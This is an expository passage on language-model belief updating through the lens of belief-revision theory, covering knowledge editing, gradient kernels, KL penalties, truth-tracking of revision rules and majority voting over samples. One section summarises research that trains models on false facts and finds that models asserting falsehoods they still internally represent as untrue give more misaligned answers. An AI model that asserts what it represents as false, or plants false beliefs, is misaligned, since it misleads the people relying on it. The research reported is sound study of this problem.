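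PropMEND uses a second network, trained on examples of facts and their consequences, to alter the weight update before the model receives it. In a separate test, the method scored 64.0 on inferences involving the kinds of facts it had trained on, but only 17.7 in the hardest test with unfamiliar kinds. A model can therefore learn to carry some facts through to their consequences, but it has not learned a general rule for doing so.

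The damage to other knowledge can be extensive. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts. Two facts are neighbours in the network if they share a person, place or thing. The researchers taught four models false replacements for known facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They also included hundreds of questions on distant subjects in the training data to limit side effects.

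The researchers then repeated questions that the models had previously answered correctly. Qwen3.5-9B got 94% of them wrong when the facts were one step from the change in the network, and 75% when they were five steps away. Across all four models, about 36% of the correct answers became wrong. Similar names explained little of this. The grading accepted only certain forms of each answer, so some of these errors may be changes in wording.

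Facts were more likely to become wrong if their answers were popular, meaning that many other facts also mention those answers. A developer might want entrenchment to have the opposite effect, although popularity is only a rough proxy for a belief's usefulness. Still, the result gives no sign that training protects widely connected knowledge.

Training on false statements may also weaken the distinction between truth and falsehood more generally. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes experiments that trained two Llama 3 models on tens of thousands of generated documents that treated a false claim as true. The experiments used three such claims, about baking cakes with frozen butter, a new dwarf planet, and mathematical results that depend on location.

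A probe measured credences from the models' hidden states. Before training, the larger model's average credence was 0.90 for obviously true statements and 0.02 for obviously false ones, a gap of 0.88. After training on the three false claims, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. True and false statements had become harder to separate with a single flat boundary in the space of hidden states. Fitting a new probe after training did not remove the effect.

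Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged. But training on maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause. The test also used only 40 statements.

In the same experiments, credences near 0 or 1 moved more than those near the middle. Random measurement error could produce some of this pattern, because unusually high or low readings tend to be less extreme when measured again. But unrelated statements showed no such trend, which suggests training contributed. If so, a high credence did not protect a belief from change.

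Even the target belief may not change when the model's answers do. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts drawn from Wikipedia's current events pages. Every resulting model asserted the false version, but probes indicated that some still represented the true version as more likely.

The more the true belief survived, the more often the models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers also compared training on a coherent story in which the false fact was true with training on answers from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and usually changed the underlying belief more deeply.

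This result shows that a new fact can affect behaviour far beyond its subject. It does not prove that the surviving belief causes the misbehaviour, since the two kinds of training data also differ in other ways. The result also makes the Success postulate hard to test, because a model can pass if researchers look only at its written answers but fail if they use a probe.

### Why gradient descent does not protect unrelated beliefs

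Developers train language models by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's error on its training examples. Because all beliefs share the same weights, a step that changes one belief can change any other.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, divides the influence of one example on another into the similarity between them, the size of the prediction error, and a normalising factor. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a language model's next word. For a statement s that the model learns as true, and any other statement t, a simplified version is:

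change in the log-odds of t ≈ η × K(t, s) × (1 − c(s))

The log-odds of a credence c are log(c ÷ (1 − c)), η is the size of the step, and c(s) is the current credence in s. The kernel K(t, s) measures how much a change in the weights that raises the credence in s also raises the credence in t. It is the inner product of the gradients for the two statements. Using log-odds removes the need for the normalising factor.

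Under this approximation, training on s leaves t unchanged only when the kernel between them is zero. The kernel can be nonzero even when s and t are logically independent, and the training objective contains no term for t.

Suppose training raises the credence in "emus cannot fly" from 0.20 to 0.95, which increases its log-odds by 4.33. Suppose also that the statement's kernel with an unrelated belief is negative and a tenth as large as its kernel with itself. If the kernels stay constant, the log-odds of the unrelated belief fall by 0.43. A credence of 0.60 then becomes 0.49, so the model no longer accepts the belief. A credence of 0.95 falls only to 0.92, but a hundred corrections of this size in random directions would typically produce a shift ten times as large, which is enough to reverse even that belief.

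The kernel is also symmetric, meaning K(t, s) equals K(s, t), whereas logical implication is not. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) identifies this symmetry as an important constraint on how neural networks learn, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry result for a single training step.

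Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 in "emus are flightless birds" and 0.6 in "emus are birds". If it becomes certain that emus are flightless birds, it should also become certain that they are birds. If it instead becomes certain that emus are birds, its credence that they are flightless birds should rise only to 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. The formula uses the same kernel in both cases, so the effects can differ only because the prediction errors differ.

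Fine-tuning may do little to change which beliefs influence one another. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel's overall pattern stays almost the same during fine-tuning, with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. Developers might therefore be able to predict some side effects by measuring the kernel before fine-tuning.

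Gradient descent has its own minimal-change principle. Among all sufficiently small weight changes of the same size, a gradient step reduces the error most. But this principle limits how far the weights move, and a small change in the weights can change many beliefs.

### What a penalty on distance preserves

A developer can add a penalty for moving away from the old model's answers. Zhang and colleagues apply one to a set of anchor questions:

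loss = error on the new fact + λ × KL(old answers ‖ new answers), added up over the anchor questions

In Qwen3.5-9B, the anchors reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The average share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 79.8% without anchors to 74.7% with random anchors and 68.0% with popular ones. But when Gemma-4-31B learned 100 new facts from another benchmark, random anchors increased this share from 9.3% to 35.1%, while popular anchors reduced it to 6.2%.

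Developers must choose which beliefs the penalty should preserve. Zhang and colleagues chose anchors with no connection to the updated facts in their network. If a developer accidentally included consequences of a new fact among the anchors, the penalty would discourage changes that the model ought to make.

The penalty also measures changes in probability, which differ from changes in belief. Lowering a credence from 0.60 to 0.49 gives a KL divergence of 0.024, while lowering one from 0.95 to 0.84 gives 0.059. If the model believes any claim with a credence above 0.5, only the first change removes a belief, even though its divergence is smaller. The average divergence can therefore be small even when the model has lost many beliefs.

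The penalty protects old mistakes as much as old knowledge. If the original model accepts all three contradictory statements about emus, and all three are anchors, the penalty works against any repair during consistency training, including the correct one.

The penalty gives less protection to knowledge the model acquires later, because it usually compares the model with a fixed earlier version. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested this in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The penalty helped preserve abilities the original model had, but was less effective at preserving successes from later training. On coding tasks, a stronger penalty also sharply limited what the model learned.

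Training can sometimes keep a model close to its original version without an explicit penalty for moving away. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers supplied by someone else. When the two methods performed similarly on a new task, reinforcement learning damaged older abilities less. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes did not reliably predict forgetting.

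In the image experiment, a network had to label pictures of even digits with any even digit and pictures of odd digits with any odd digit. Many sets of answers were equally acceptable, much as a contradiction can have several possible repairs. Supervised training imposed an arbitrary set, while reinforcement learning tended towards one close to the network's existing answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest acceptable set and trained a network to imitate it, that network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

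Whether reinforcement learning or supervised training causes less forgetting may depend on the original model. In a simplified analysis, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that supervised training can cause less forgetting when the original distribution of answers has a single peak. Reinforcement learning causes less when there are several peaks, which is probably closer to real language models.

Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a claim that the model almost never produces, because it can reward only answers that the model generates. It may therefore preserve old beliefs partly by failing to introduce new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured performance on broad tests of ability, and those scores could stay the same even if many individual beliefs changed.

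### Testing the postulates on weight updates

None of these experiments tests the full set of AGM postulates on changes to a language model's weights. A direct test could begin with a model that has learned a collection of invented facts with known logical relations. Researchers would measure its beliefs, train separate copies on chosen statements, and measure the beliefs again:

| Postulate | Test |
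|---|---|
| Success | Train a copy on p and check whether it accepts p in written answers, in multiple-choice questions and according to a probe. |
| Closure | Check whether it also accepts what follows from its beliefs together. |
| Inclusion | Check whether it has gained any belief that does not follow from its old beliefs and p. |
| Vacuity | Choose a p that contradicts none of the old beliefs, and check that all of them survive. |
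| Consistency | Choose a p that contradicts an old belief, and look for contradictions among the new beliefs. |
| Extensionality | Train two copies on logically equivalent statements and compare their beliefs. |
| DP2 | Train one copy on p and then on a q that contradicts it, train another only on q, and compare the two. |

Some answers will change for reasons unrelated to the new statement, so the researchers would also need to train copies of the model on neutral text for the same length of time, and do several runs with the training examples in different orders. They would count a violation only if it was larger than the differences among these copies.

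A model could pass these tests without having a stable entrenchment ordering. Researchers can test for one by creating conflicts between pairs of beliefs. Suppose the original model believes that emus lay green eggs, live in Australia and are birds. One copy learns that the first two beliefs are not both true, and gives up the belief about eggs. Another learns that the last two are not both true, and gives up the belief about Australia. If the model has a transitive ordering, a third copy that learns that the first and last are not both true should give up the belief about eggs.

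The new statements and the prediction here are fixed before training, unlike the sentences in Aravanis's proof. With enough beliefs, researchers could infer an ordering from half of the conflicts and use it to predict the rest. If the predictions did no better than chance, the model would not be following a stable entrenchment ordering. If they succeeded, researchers could repeat the test with a distance penalty or with reinforcement learning to see whether the training method changes which beliefs the model gives up first.

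## Whether minimal change leads to the truth

A model could satisfy every AGM postulate and still hold mostly false beliefs, because the postulates concern how beliefs fit together and how many survive a change. The philosopher Kevin Kelly writes on his homepage that he was astonished that belief revision theorists had never checked how well their rules lead to the truth. Formal learning theory, which studies mathematically how a reasoner can get from observations to correct conclusions, provides a way to check. A repair rule is truth-tracking if, under stated conditions, the beliefs it produces become true as evidence accumulates.

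### Settling on the right answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* explains the standard of success with an example about ravens. Someone wants to know whether all ravens are black and sees one raven after another. No number of black ravens proves the generalisation. But a person who believes it from the start, and drops it on seeing the first raven of another colour, ends up right whether or not it is true. A sceptic who refuses to generalise ends up right only if a raven of another colour turns up. To meet the standard, a reasoner must eventually reach the truth and stay there, but need not prove it or be certain of having reached it.

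Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, apply this standard to revision rules. Their test has three ingredients:

- a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual one;
- a set of possible observations, such that no two worlds make exactly the same observations true;
- an endless stream of observations, which contains only true ones and eventually contains every true one, in any order and with any repetitions.

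The reasoner starts with a plausibility order, revises it after each observation, and believes whatever holds in the top-ranked worlds. A revision rule identifies a world in the limit if, for every such stream from that world, it eventually ranks that world alone at the top and keeps it there. To solve a problem, a rule must identify every world in the set this way, since any of them could be the actual one.

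Some problems are too hard for any method. A problem is learnable if at least one method solves it, and a rule is universal if it solves every learnable problem, given a starting order that suits the problem.

### Three ways to change an order

Suppose a model considers whether emus can fly and whether their eggs are green. It initially ranks the four possibilities from most to least plausible: emus fly and lay non-green eggs; they are flightless and lay non-green eggs; they fly and lay green eggs; they are flightless and lay green eggs. The last is true. The model then learns that emus cannot fly.

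| Rule | What it does | New order, most plausible first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Deletes every world where the observation is false. | Flightless, other eggs; flightless, green eggs |
| Lexicographic revision | Moves all worlds where the observation is true above all the others, and keeps the old order within each group. | Flightless, other eggs; flightless, green eggs; flying, other eggs; flying, green eggs |
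| Minimal revision | Moves only the most plausible worlds where the observation is true to the top, and leaves the rest as they were. | Flightless, other eggs; flying, other eggs; flying, green eggs; flightless, green eggs |

(Conditioning here is the Bayesian rule of that name applied to a ranking instead of probabilities.)

At this point the three rules produce the same beliefs. Lexicographic and minimal revision both satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, so those postulates give no reason to prefer either. The rules differ once the model learns that emu eggs are green. Under conditioning or lexicographic revision, it believes that emus are flightless and lay green eggs. Under minimal revision, the highest-ranked world with green eggs is the one where emus fly, so the model goes back to believing that they fly, even though both observations were true and do not conflict.

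If the same two observations keep alternating, a model that uses minimal revision never reaches the truth. It keeps switching between "flightless, with eggs of another colour" and "flying, with green eggs".

### A problem that minimal revision cannot solve

Minimal revision would have reached the truth in the emu case with a different starting order. But Baltag and colleagues proved that for some learnable problems, it can't reach the truth from any starting order. Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, meaning that they can reach the truth in every learnable problem if given a suitable starting order.

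An example with three possible worlds shows this. Suppose a nature reserve contains only emus (world u), only dingoes (world t), or both (world s). Visitors can report "there are emus" (p) or "there are dingoes" (q), but they cannot report that either animal is absent. So u yields only p, t yields only q, and s yields both.

Conditioning solves this problem if u and t start ahead of s. When the reserve contains only emus, the first report deletes t, and u stays ahead of s forever. When it contains both animals, the two reports delete t and u, and s remains.

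Minimal revision fails from every starting order:

1. Suppose s starts ahead of u or level with it. If the reserve contains only emus, every report is p, which is true in s as well, so u never gets ahead of s. The same holds for t.
2. To identify u and t, the model must therefore start with both of them ahead of s.
3. Suppose the reserve then turns out to contain both animals. Each report of emus moves u to the top, and each report of dingoes moves t to the top. A more plausible world always fits the latest report, so s never moves.

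Lexicographic revision avoids the trap because its order preserves information about earlier reports. After a report of emus, it ranks s above t because s fits the report and t does not. When a report of dingoes follows, s is the highest-ranked world that fits the new report. Minimal revision leaves s below t after the first report, so when the second arrives, its order does not record that s fitted the first report better.

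### When forgetting is right

This loss of earlier observations is not always a mistake. Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, studies minimal revision, also called natural revision, using the example of a man whose cat escapes at a railway station. The man believes the cat is outside, and then hears meowing from under a parked pickup. A station employee then phones to say the cat is in the station. The man should stop believing the cat is outside but keep believing he heard meowing. If he initially considers all possibilities equally plausible, minimal revision makes him give up both beliefs.

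In a second version, the man sees something cat-like moving under the pickup and concludes that it is a cat because he believes his own cat is out there. After the phone call he no longer has much reason to think so, and this time minimal revision gives the right result.

Both versions have the same form: believe x, believe y, believe not x. No rule that uses only these sentences can give the right answer in both. According to Liberatore, minimal revision accepts every new belief only under present conditions, as if the man had learned "if the cat is outside, I hear meowing". That suits a conclusion drawn from other beliefs but not a direct observation. The learning test consists entirely of direct observations, so it tests minimal revision where it works worst.

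### Where minimal revision succeeds

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) responds to the negative result by describing problems that minimal revision does solve. One large class is the finitely identifiable problems, where every world has some finite set of true observations that are not all true in any other world. In such a problem, a reasoner can eventually know which world is actual, rather than settle on it without knowing.

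The proof starts with all worlds ranked equally. The actual world fits every observation, so it stays among the top-ranked worlds. Every other world fails to fit at least one observation in the identifying set. When that observation arrives, the other world drops below the actual one and stays there. In the reserve, world u has no identifying set, because its only observation is also true in s.

Minimal revision also solves every problem that has finitely many worlds and allows negative observations, meaning that whenever a statement can be observed, so can its negation. If visitors to the reserve could also establish that there are no dingoes, then "emus" and "no dingoes" together would identify u, and "emus" and "dingoes" together would identify s. Baltag and colleagues offered a four-world counterexample, but it contains observations whose negations cannot be observed. With infinitely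 many worlds, minimal revision can fail even when negative observations are possible.

Whether minimal revision leads to the truth depends on the starting order of plausibility. Baccini and colleagues characterise the orders that work for problems with finitely many worlds. Each world must have an observation that is true in it and false in every more plausible world. If other worlds are equally plausible, then for each of them, the world must have such an observation that is also false in that rival. The order in the emu example fails this condition, because "emus cannot fly" is true in one more plausible world and "their eggs are green" is true in another. When all four observations are possible in that problem, the only starting order that works ranks all four worlds as equally plausible. A language model that has had any training treats some such possibilities as more plausible than others,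 so it would not meet this condition.

Conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed from a wider range of starting orders, and both succeed from exactly the same ones. If the order ranks all the worlds, each world must have a finite set of true observations that rules out every other world not ranked strictly below it. In practice this favours worlds that make fewer observations true. Gierasimczuk and Skafte compare this preference to Occam's razor in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*. For example, a model that starts out believing that a reserve contains both emus and dingoes will never learn that it contains only emus, since no report of an emu counts against dingoes. A model that starts out believing that the reserve contains only emus will drop that belief as soon as someone reports a dingo.

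In problems with infinitely many worlds, even the best rules may need an unusual starting order. Baltag and colleagues give an example equivalent to learning a number from upper limits. Suppose observers report that the reserve has at most 12 emus, at most 10, at most 15, and so on. The right method is to believe the largest number that the reports still allow. But if the true number is 10 and the starting order makes a smaller number, such as 3, the most plausible, no report will ever contradict 3, so the model will keep believing it. The order has to rank each number below the next larger one, so that no number is most plausible until the first report arrives. Standard versions of AGM forbid such orders, and Baltag and colleagues prove that a rule cannot be universal under this restriction if it keeps its current belief whenever a new observation fits it.

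### How often the rules fail

A universality theorem shows only whether a rule ever fails. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, measured how often rules fail, using random problems with about five worlds and 12 possible observations. They ran several series of 200 tests. In each test, the program randomly picked an actual world and a starting order, then supplied a sequence of true observations two to four items longer than the number of possible observations.

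| Rule | Share of tests in which it found the actual world |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | 94–98% |
| Lexicographic revision | 97–99% |
| Minimal revision | 77–82% |

Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but they still failed sometimes because the program did not exclude unlearnable problems or choose starting orders that suited each problem. Minimal revision failed in about one test in five, even though the problems were fairly easy because they were small and had many possible observations. Success rates fell as the number of worlds grew and rose with the number of possible observations. A language model has beliefs about vastly more possibilities than these tests covered, so the figures are better evidence of how the rules rank than of how often they would fail in training.

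### When some observations are false

The discussion so far has assumed that every observation is true. Baltag and colleagues also consider streams of observations with finitely many errors, where a later observation corrects each error by stating the opposite. They assume that if something can be observed, its negation can be too.

Conditioning does badly here because a single false observation rules out the actual world, and no later correction can restore it as a possibility. A Bayesian avoids this by treating the report as the evidence, rather than the claim itself.

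Lexicographic revision remains successful because a correction completely cancels the error. Suppose a model receives the false report p, then any series of other reports, then the correction "not p". The correction ranks every world where p is false above every world where p is true. The false report changed only how worlds in one group ranked against worlds in the other, and the correction overrides all of those rankings. The final order is the same as if the false report had never arrived.

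Minimal revision loses the guarantee that it had for problems with finitely many worlds. Baccini and colleagues prove this with a four-world problem that can again be about emus. All four worlds start level:

| Report | True? | Top-ranked worlds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Emu eggs are not green | No | Flightless, other eggs; flying, other eggs |
| Emus can fly | No | Flying, other eggs |
| Emus cannot fly | Yes | Flightless, other eggs |
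| Emu eggs are green | Yes | Flightless, green eggs; flying, green eggs |

If every later report repeats that the eggs are green, the tie is never broken, and the model still has no belief about whether emus can fly, even though it has received a correction about flight. Ranking all worlds as equally plausible was the only starting order that worked with perfect data, so no starting order works once errors are possible.

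One more report that emus cannot fly would break this tie, but a slightly longer series can produce an error that repeating true reports never fixes. Suppose all four worlds start level again and the reports are "not green" (false), "cannot fly" (true), "green" (true), "can fly" (false) and "not green" (false). The order from the top is then: flightless with other eggs; flying with green eggs; flightless with green eggs; flying with other eggs. If all later reports are true and alternate between "cannot fly" and "green", the top world alternates between the first two. The true world, flightless with green eggs, stays third even though later reports have corrected every false one.

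### Waiting for repeated evidence

A reasoner can guard against errors by ignoring a report that contradicts its current beliefs until the report has arrived several times. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model this with a stubbornness function, which assigns each statement the number of contrary reports needed before the reasoner revises its beliefs. They treat this stubbornness as a form of confirmation bias, but note that engineers sometimes build it in deliberately, as when an email service allows a few wrong passwords before locking an account.

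They prove that stubborn methods are not universal, even when they use conditioning or lexicographic revision and the data are perfectly accurate. In the example of the four emu worlds, suppose the model revises a belief only after two contrary reports. The stream contains one report that emus cannot fly, followed only by repeated reports that their eggs are green. The stream is true and complete, but the model never acts on the report about flight. If it started out ranking "flying, green eggs" level with or above "flightless, green eggs", it never finds the truth. With the opposite ranking, it would fail in the world where emus do fly if the stream contained only one report of this.

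The guarantee holds again if every true observation appears infinitely often (learning theorists call such streams "fat"), because each one then passes any finite threshold. In the simulations, with short streams and random thresholds from 1 to 5, the stubborn versions of all the rules did worse than the ordinary ones.

When applied to training data, a threshold therefore disfavors facts that few documents mention. Measuring entrenchment by agreement in the training text would do the same.

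### What carries over to training

The positive theorems rest on strong assumptions about the data that training data violate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that large text collections inevitably contain errors and half-truths, and argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even on error-free text. Nothing ensures that a correction follows each false statement. When developers shuffle the text, the correction is as likely to come before the error as after it. Lexicographic revision always accepts the latest report, so a model that followed it would then keep the falsehood about half the time.

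Results on a related task suggest that the rate of errors matters. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. The learner can succeed for every countable collection of candidate languages if and only if the share of bad examples shrinks towards zero. If the share stays constant, the learner can succeed only for some collections. Identifying the language, which is closer to finding the actual world, is impossible for many simple collections even with perfect data. These are worst-case results, in which an adversary chooses the examples and their order. Web text is not chosen this way, but there is no reason to expect its share of errors to shrink as developers collect more.

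Experiments show that ordinary training can favour truth over some kinds of error. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

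With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and below 50% in three smaller models. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of that shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so these models showed no real preference either way. With a different false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution's share was 55.6%. Systematic errors therefore do not always survive, and Krestnikov's measurements do not explain the difference. But a false system that is as regular as the truth can survive training as well as the truth does, and it would contain no contradiction for consistency training to repair.

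The theorems also assume that the actual world is among those the reasoner considers. Suppose emus are flightless and lay green eggs, and a model considers only the other three combinations of flying or flightless emus with green or other eggs. Even if it receives only true reports, both rules fail, despite being universal. Conditioning soon deletes all three worlds, and lexicographic revision alternates forever between flightless emus with other eggs and flying emus with green ones.

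A more modest goal is to find the best available candidate. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) does this for languages by looking for the candidate that covers as much of the data as possible. If there is a best candidate, the expected gap between it and the learner's choice can shrink almost exponentially as data accumulate. If every candidate can be improved on, progress can be arbitrarily slow. However, a candidate that permits every possible sentence covers all the data, just as a model could fit all its evidence by believing almost nothing. The paper therefore also studies a stricter goal, which rejects a candidate if a narrower one inside it covers the data equally well.

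The failure of minimal revision matters to developers who correct models one fact at a time. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) proves that minimal revision, given the right sentences, can turn an order with all worlds level into any order. In the reserve, it fails because the emus and the dingoes are reported separately. A single report that both animals live there would move s to the top, and later reports of either animal would leave it there. Training on related corrections together may protect earlier ones for the same reason. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on related facts one at a time and another copy on the same facts in combined statements, then checking which copy still accepts all of them.

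## When agreement among many answers is evidence of truth

Merging combines many reports at once, whereas revision takes in one observation after another, so merging needs its own test of whether it leads to the truth. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, distinguish two aims of merging. In the synthesis view, the merged result should represent the sources as faithfully as possible. In the epistemic view, it should come as close as possible to the true state of the world. The epistemic view applies to merging beliefs, such as whether emus can fly, but not to merging wishes, such as those of the flat owners who disagreed about a swimming pool, because there is no "true wish" to discover.

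A developer who wants to make a model's beliefs more accurate needs to know when agreement among sources is evidence that they are right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If they vote independently, and each has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half, then the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. These are the figures for voters who are each right 60% of the time:

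| Independent voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 60% as voters are added, so it becomes less likely to fall below half. This requires the votes to be independent. If 100 voters copy the first one, all 101 votes are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time.

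*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five assumptions behind the original theorem: equal competence, better-than-chance reliability, independence, one vote from everybody, and exactly two options. Later theorems relax some of them. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the result to any finite number of options, with the most popular answer winning. Each voter then only has to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. The correct answer can win with 30% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 25%.

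When votes are independent, the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the lead and not on the size of the group. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for two options. If each adviser is right with probability p, and the majority leads by d votes, then

chance that the majority is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^d)

If independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority in an 8 to 6 vote has an 84.5% chance of being right. The chance is the same for a 51 to 49 vote because the lead is also two.

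### Sources that leave several possibilities open

A document about emus may say nothing about whether they fly, so it rules out some possible worlds and leaves others open. Everaere and colleagues extend the jury theorem to such sources. A world's score is the number of sources that leave it open. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Independence.** Given the true world, what one source leaves open provides no further information about what another leaves open.
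- **Homogeneity.** Each world has the same probability of being left open by every source.
- **Reliability.** Every source is more likely to leave open the true world than any particular false one.

The chance that the true world has the highest score then approaches 1 as the number of sources grows. The proof again uses the law of large numbers:

1. Let p be the probability that a source leaves open the true world, and q the highest such probability for any false world. Reliability means that p is greater than q.
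2. With enough sources, the share that leaves open each world almost certainly falls within (p − q) ÷ 2 of its own probability.
3. The true world's share is then above the midpoint between p and q, and every false world's share is below it.

A source can meet the reliability condition even if it usually rules out the truth. A source that never rules anything out fails the condition, because it is just as likely to leave open any false world as the true one. The gap between p and q largely determines how many sources are needed. In a simulation with 128 worlds and p = 0.9, finding the true world more than 90% of the time took 40 sources when q was 0.6 and 800 when q was 0.85.

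Everaere and colleagues turn this into a truth-tracking postulate, which requires the merged result to single out the true world with a probability that approaches 1 under the three conditions. Adding up drastic distances, which count any difference between two worlds as 1, satisfies the postulate because it chooses the worlds with the highest score. Adding up Hamming distances, which count the statements on which two worlds differ, does not satisfy it.

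Suppose that 40% of sources describe emus as flightless birds, 30% as flying birds, and 30% as flying animals that are not birds:

| World | Average drastic distance | Average Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| Emus are flightless birds | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Emus are flying birds | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Emus can fly and are not birds | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Emus are flightless and not birds | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The true description is the most common one, so the reliability condition holds. Hamming distance still gives "flying birds", because 60% of the sources say that emus fly and 70% say that they are birds. More sources in the same proportions would only make that result more certain. Leximax with Hamming distance, which is meant to keep the result close to every source, also gives "flying birds".

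All these operators satisfy the nine IC postulates for merging, so the postulates neither guarantee truth-tracking nor rule it out. A developer would have to check separately whether merging leads to true beliefs.

### Each operator assumes a pattern of error

The truth-tracking postulate describes what happens as the number of sources grows without limit, but a developer has a fixed set of reports. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2020), in *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, ask which possible world best explains such a set. They start with a noise model, which specifies how likely each possible set of reports is in each possible world. A maximum likelihood estimator then chooses the world in which the actual reports are most probable.

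| Assumption | Postulates that follow |
|---|---|
| The operator is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model | IC0, IC1, IC3, IC7 and IC8 |
| In addition, the sources err independently | IC5 and IC6 as well |

IC5 and IC6 concern combining two groups of sources. If the groups err independently, the probability of all their reports is the probability of the first group's reports times the probability of the second's, so a world that maximizes both probabilities also maximizes their product.

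IC2 and IC4 do not follow. IC2 requires merging to keep everything the sources say when they don't conflict. But if two guides usually mistake rheas for emus and emus for ostriches, and both report an emu, the bird is probably a rhea. IC4 forbids favouring either of two sources, which makes little sense if we know one is more accurate. Both postulates suit the synthesis view better than the epistemic one.

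Liberatore's cautious method accepts only what holds under every possible weighting of the sources. It violates IC8, so by the same result it is not a maximum likelihood estimator for any noise model.

Everaere and colleagues match two common operators to patterns of error:

- **Errors over whole worlds.** Each source misjudges each world with the same probability, below one half. It may exclude the true world or leave open a false one, and a false world that resembles the truth is no more tempting than any other. Adding up drastic distances is the maximum likelihood estimator for this pattern.
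- **Errors over single statements.** The more statements a false world gets wrong, the less likely a source is to leave it open. Adding up Hamming distances is the estimator for this pattern.

A simple case shows why Hamming distance fits the second pattern. Suppose every source describes the world completely and gets each statement wrong independently with probability 0.2. A wrong answer is then a quarter as probable as a right one (0.2 ÷ 0.8). If a candidate world disagrees with the sources on D statements in total, the probability of their reports given that world is proportional to (1/4)^D. Since D is the total Hamming distance, the reports are most probable under the world where that distance is lowest.

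Leximax is also a maximum likelihood estimator, but only for a noise model in which one large error by a single source is less probable than small errors by all of them. Errors in samples from a language model are not distributed that way.

Choosing an operator therefore means assuming a pattern of error. A developer can check that assumption by asking the model groups of connected questions with known answers and looking for patterns in its mistakes. If they mostly affect one statement at a time, Hamming distance is appropriate. If the model tends to give complete but mistaken accounts, such as describing a different bird, drastic distance fits better. Everaere and colleagues suggest compiling a catalogue that pairs noise models with suitable operators. Both of their examples assume independent sources, so the catalogue would need other entries for sources that share mistakes.

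### Repeated samples from one model

Samples from one model easily meet some of the conditions. When developers repeat a prompt with the same settings, every answer comes from the same distribution, so the samples are homogeneous. They are also nearly independent once the question is fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted 500 maths problems 256 times each. The model's chance of solving a given problem hardly changed between sessions, with a correlation of about 0.0007.

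However, the jury theorem requires a stronger condition, independence given the truth. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors usually respond to a shared body of evidence, which may be misleading, rather than directly to the facts of the case. A model's weights and prompt play the same role for its samples. More samples show more accurately what the model tends to answer, but they add no new information about emus.

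There are two equivalent ways to describe why a majority of a model's samples can be wrong. For a single question, the samples are independent, but the correct answer may not be the most likely one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time. Across many questions, the model may usually be right, but its samples all fail on the same questions.

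In Bay and Yearick's data, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct for 88% of the problems. The most common answer was correct for only 45%, and this figure barely changed after about 64 attempts. The correct answer had a majority for 20% of the problems. In many of the others, it was still the most common answer because the wrong answers were scattered, as List and Goodin's theorem allows.

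Statisticians summarise shared error by an effective number of votes. If n votes have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

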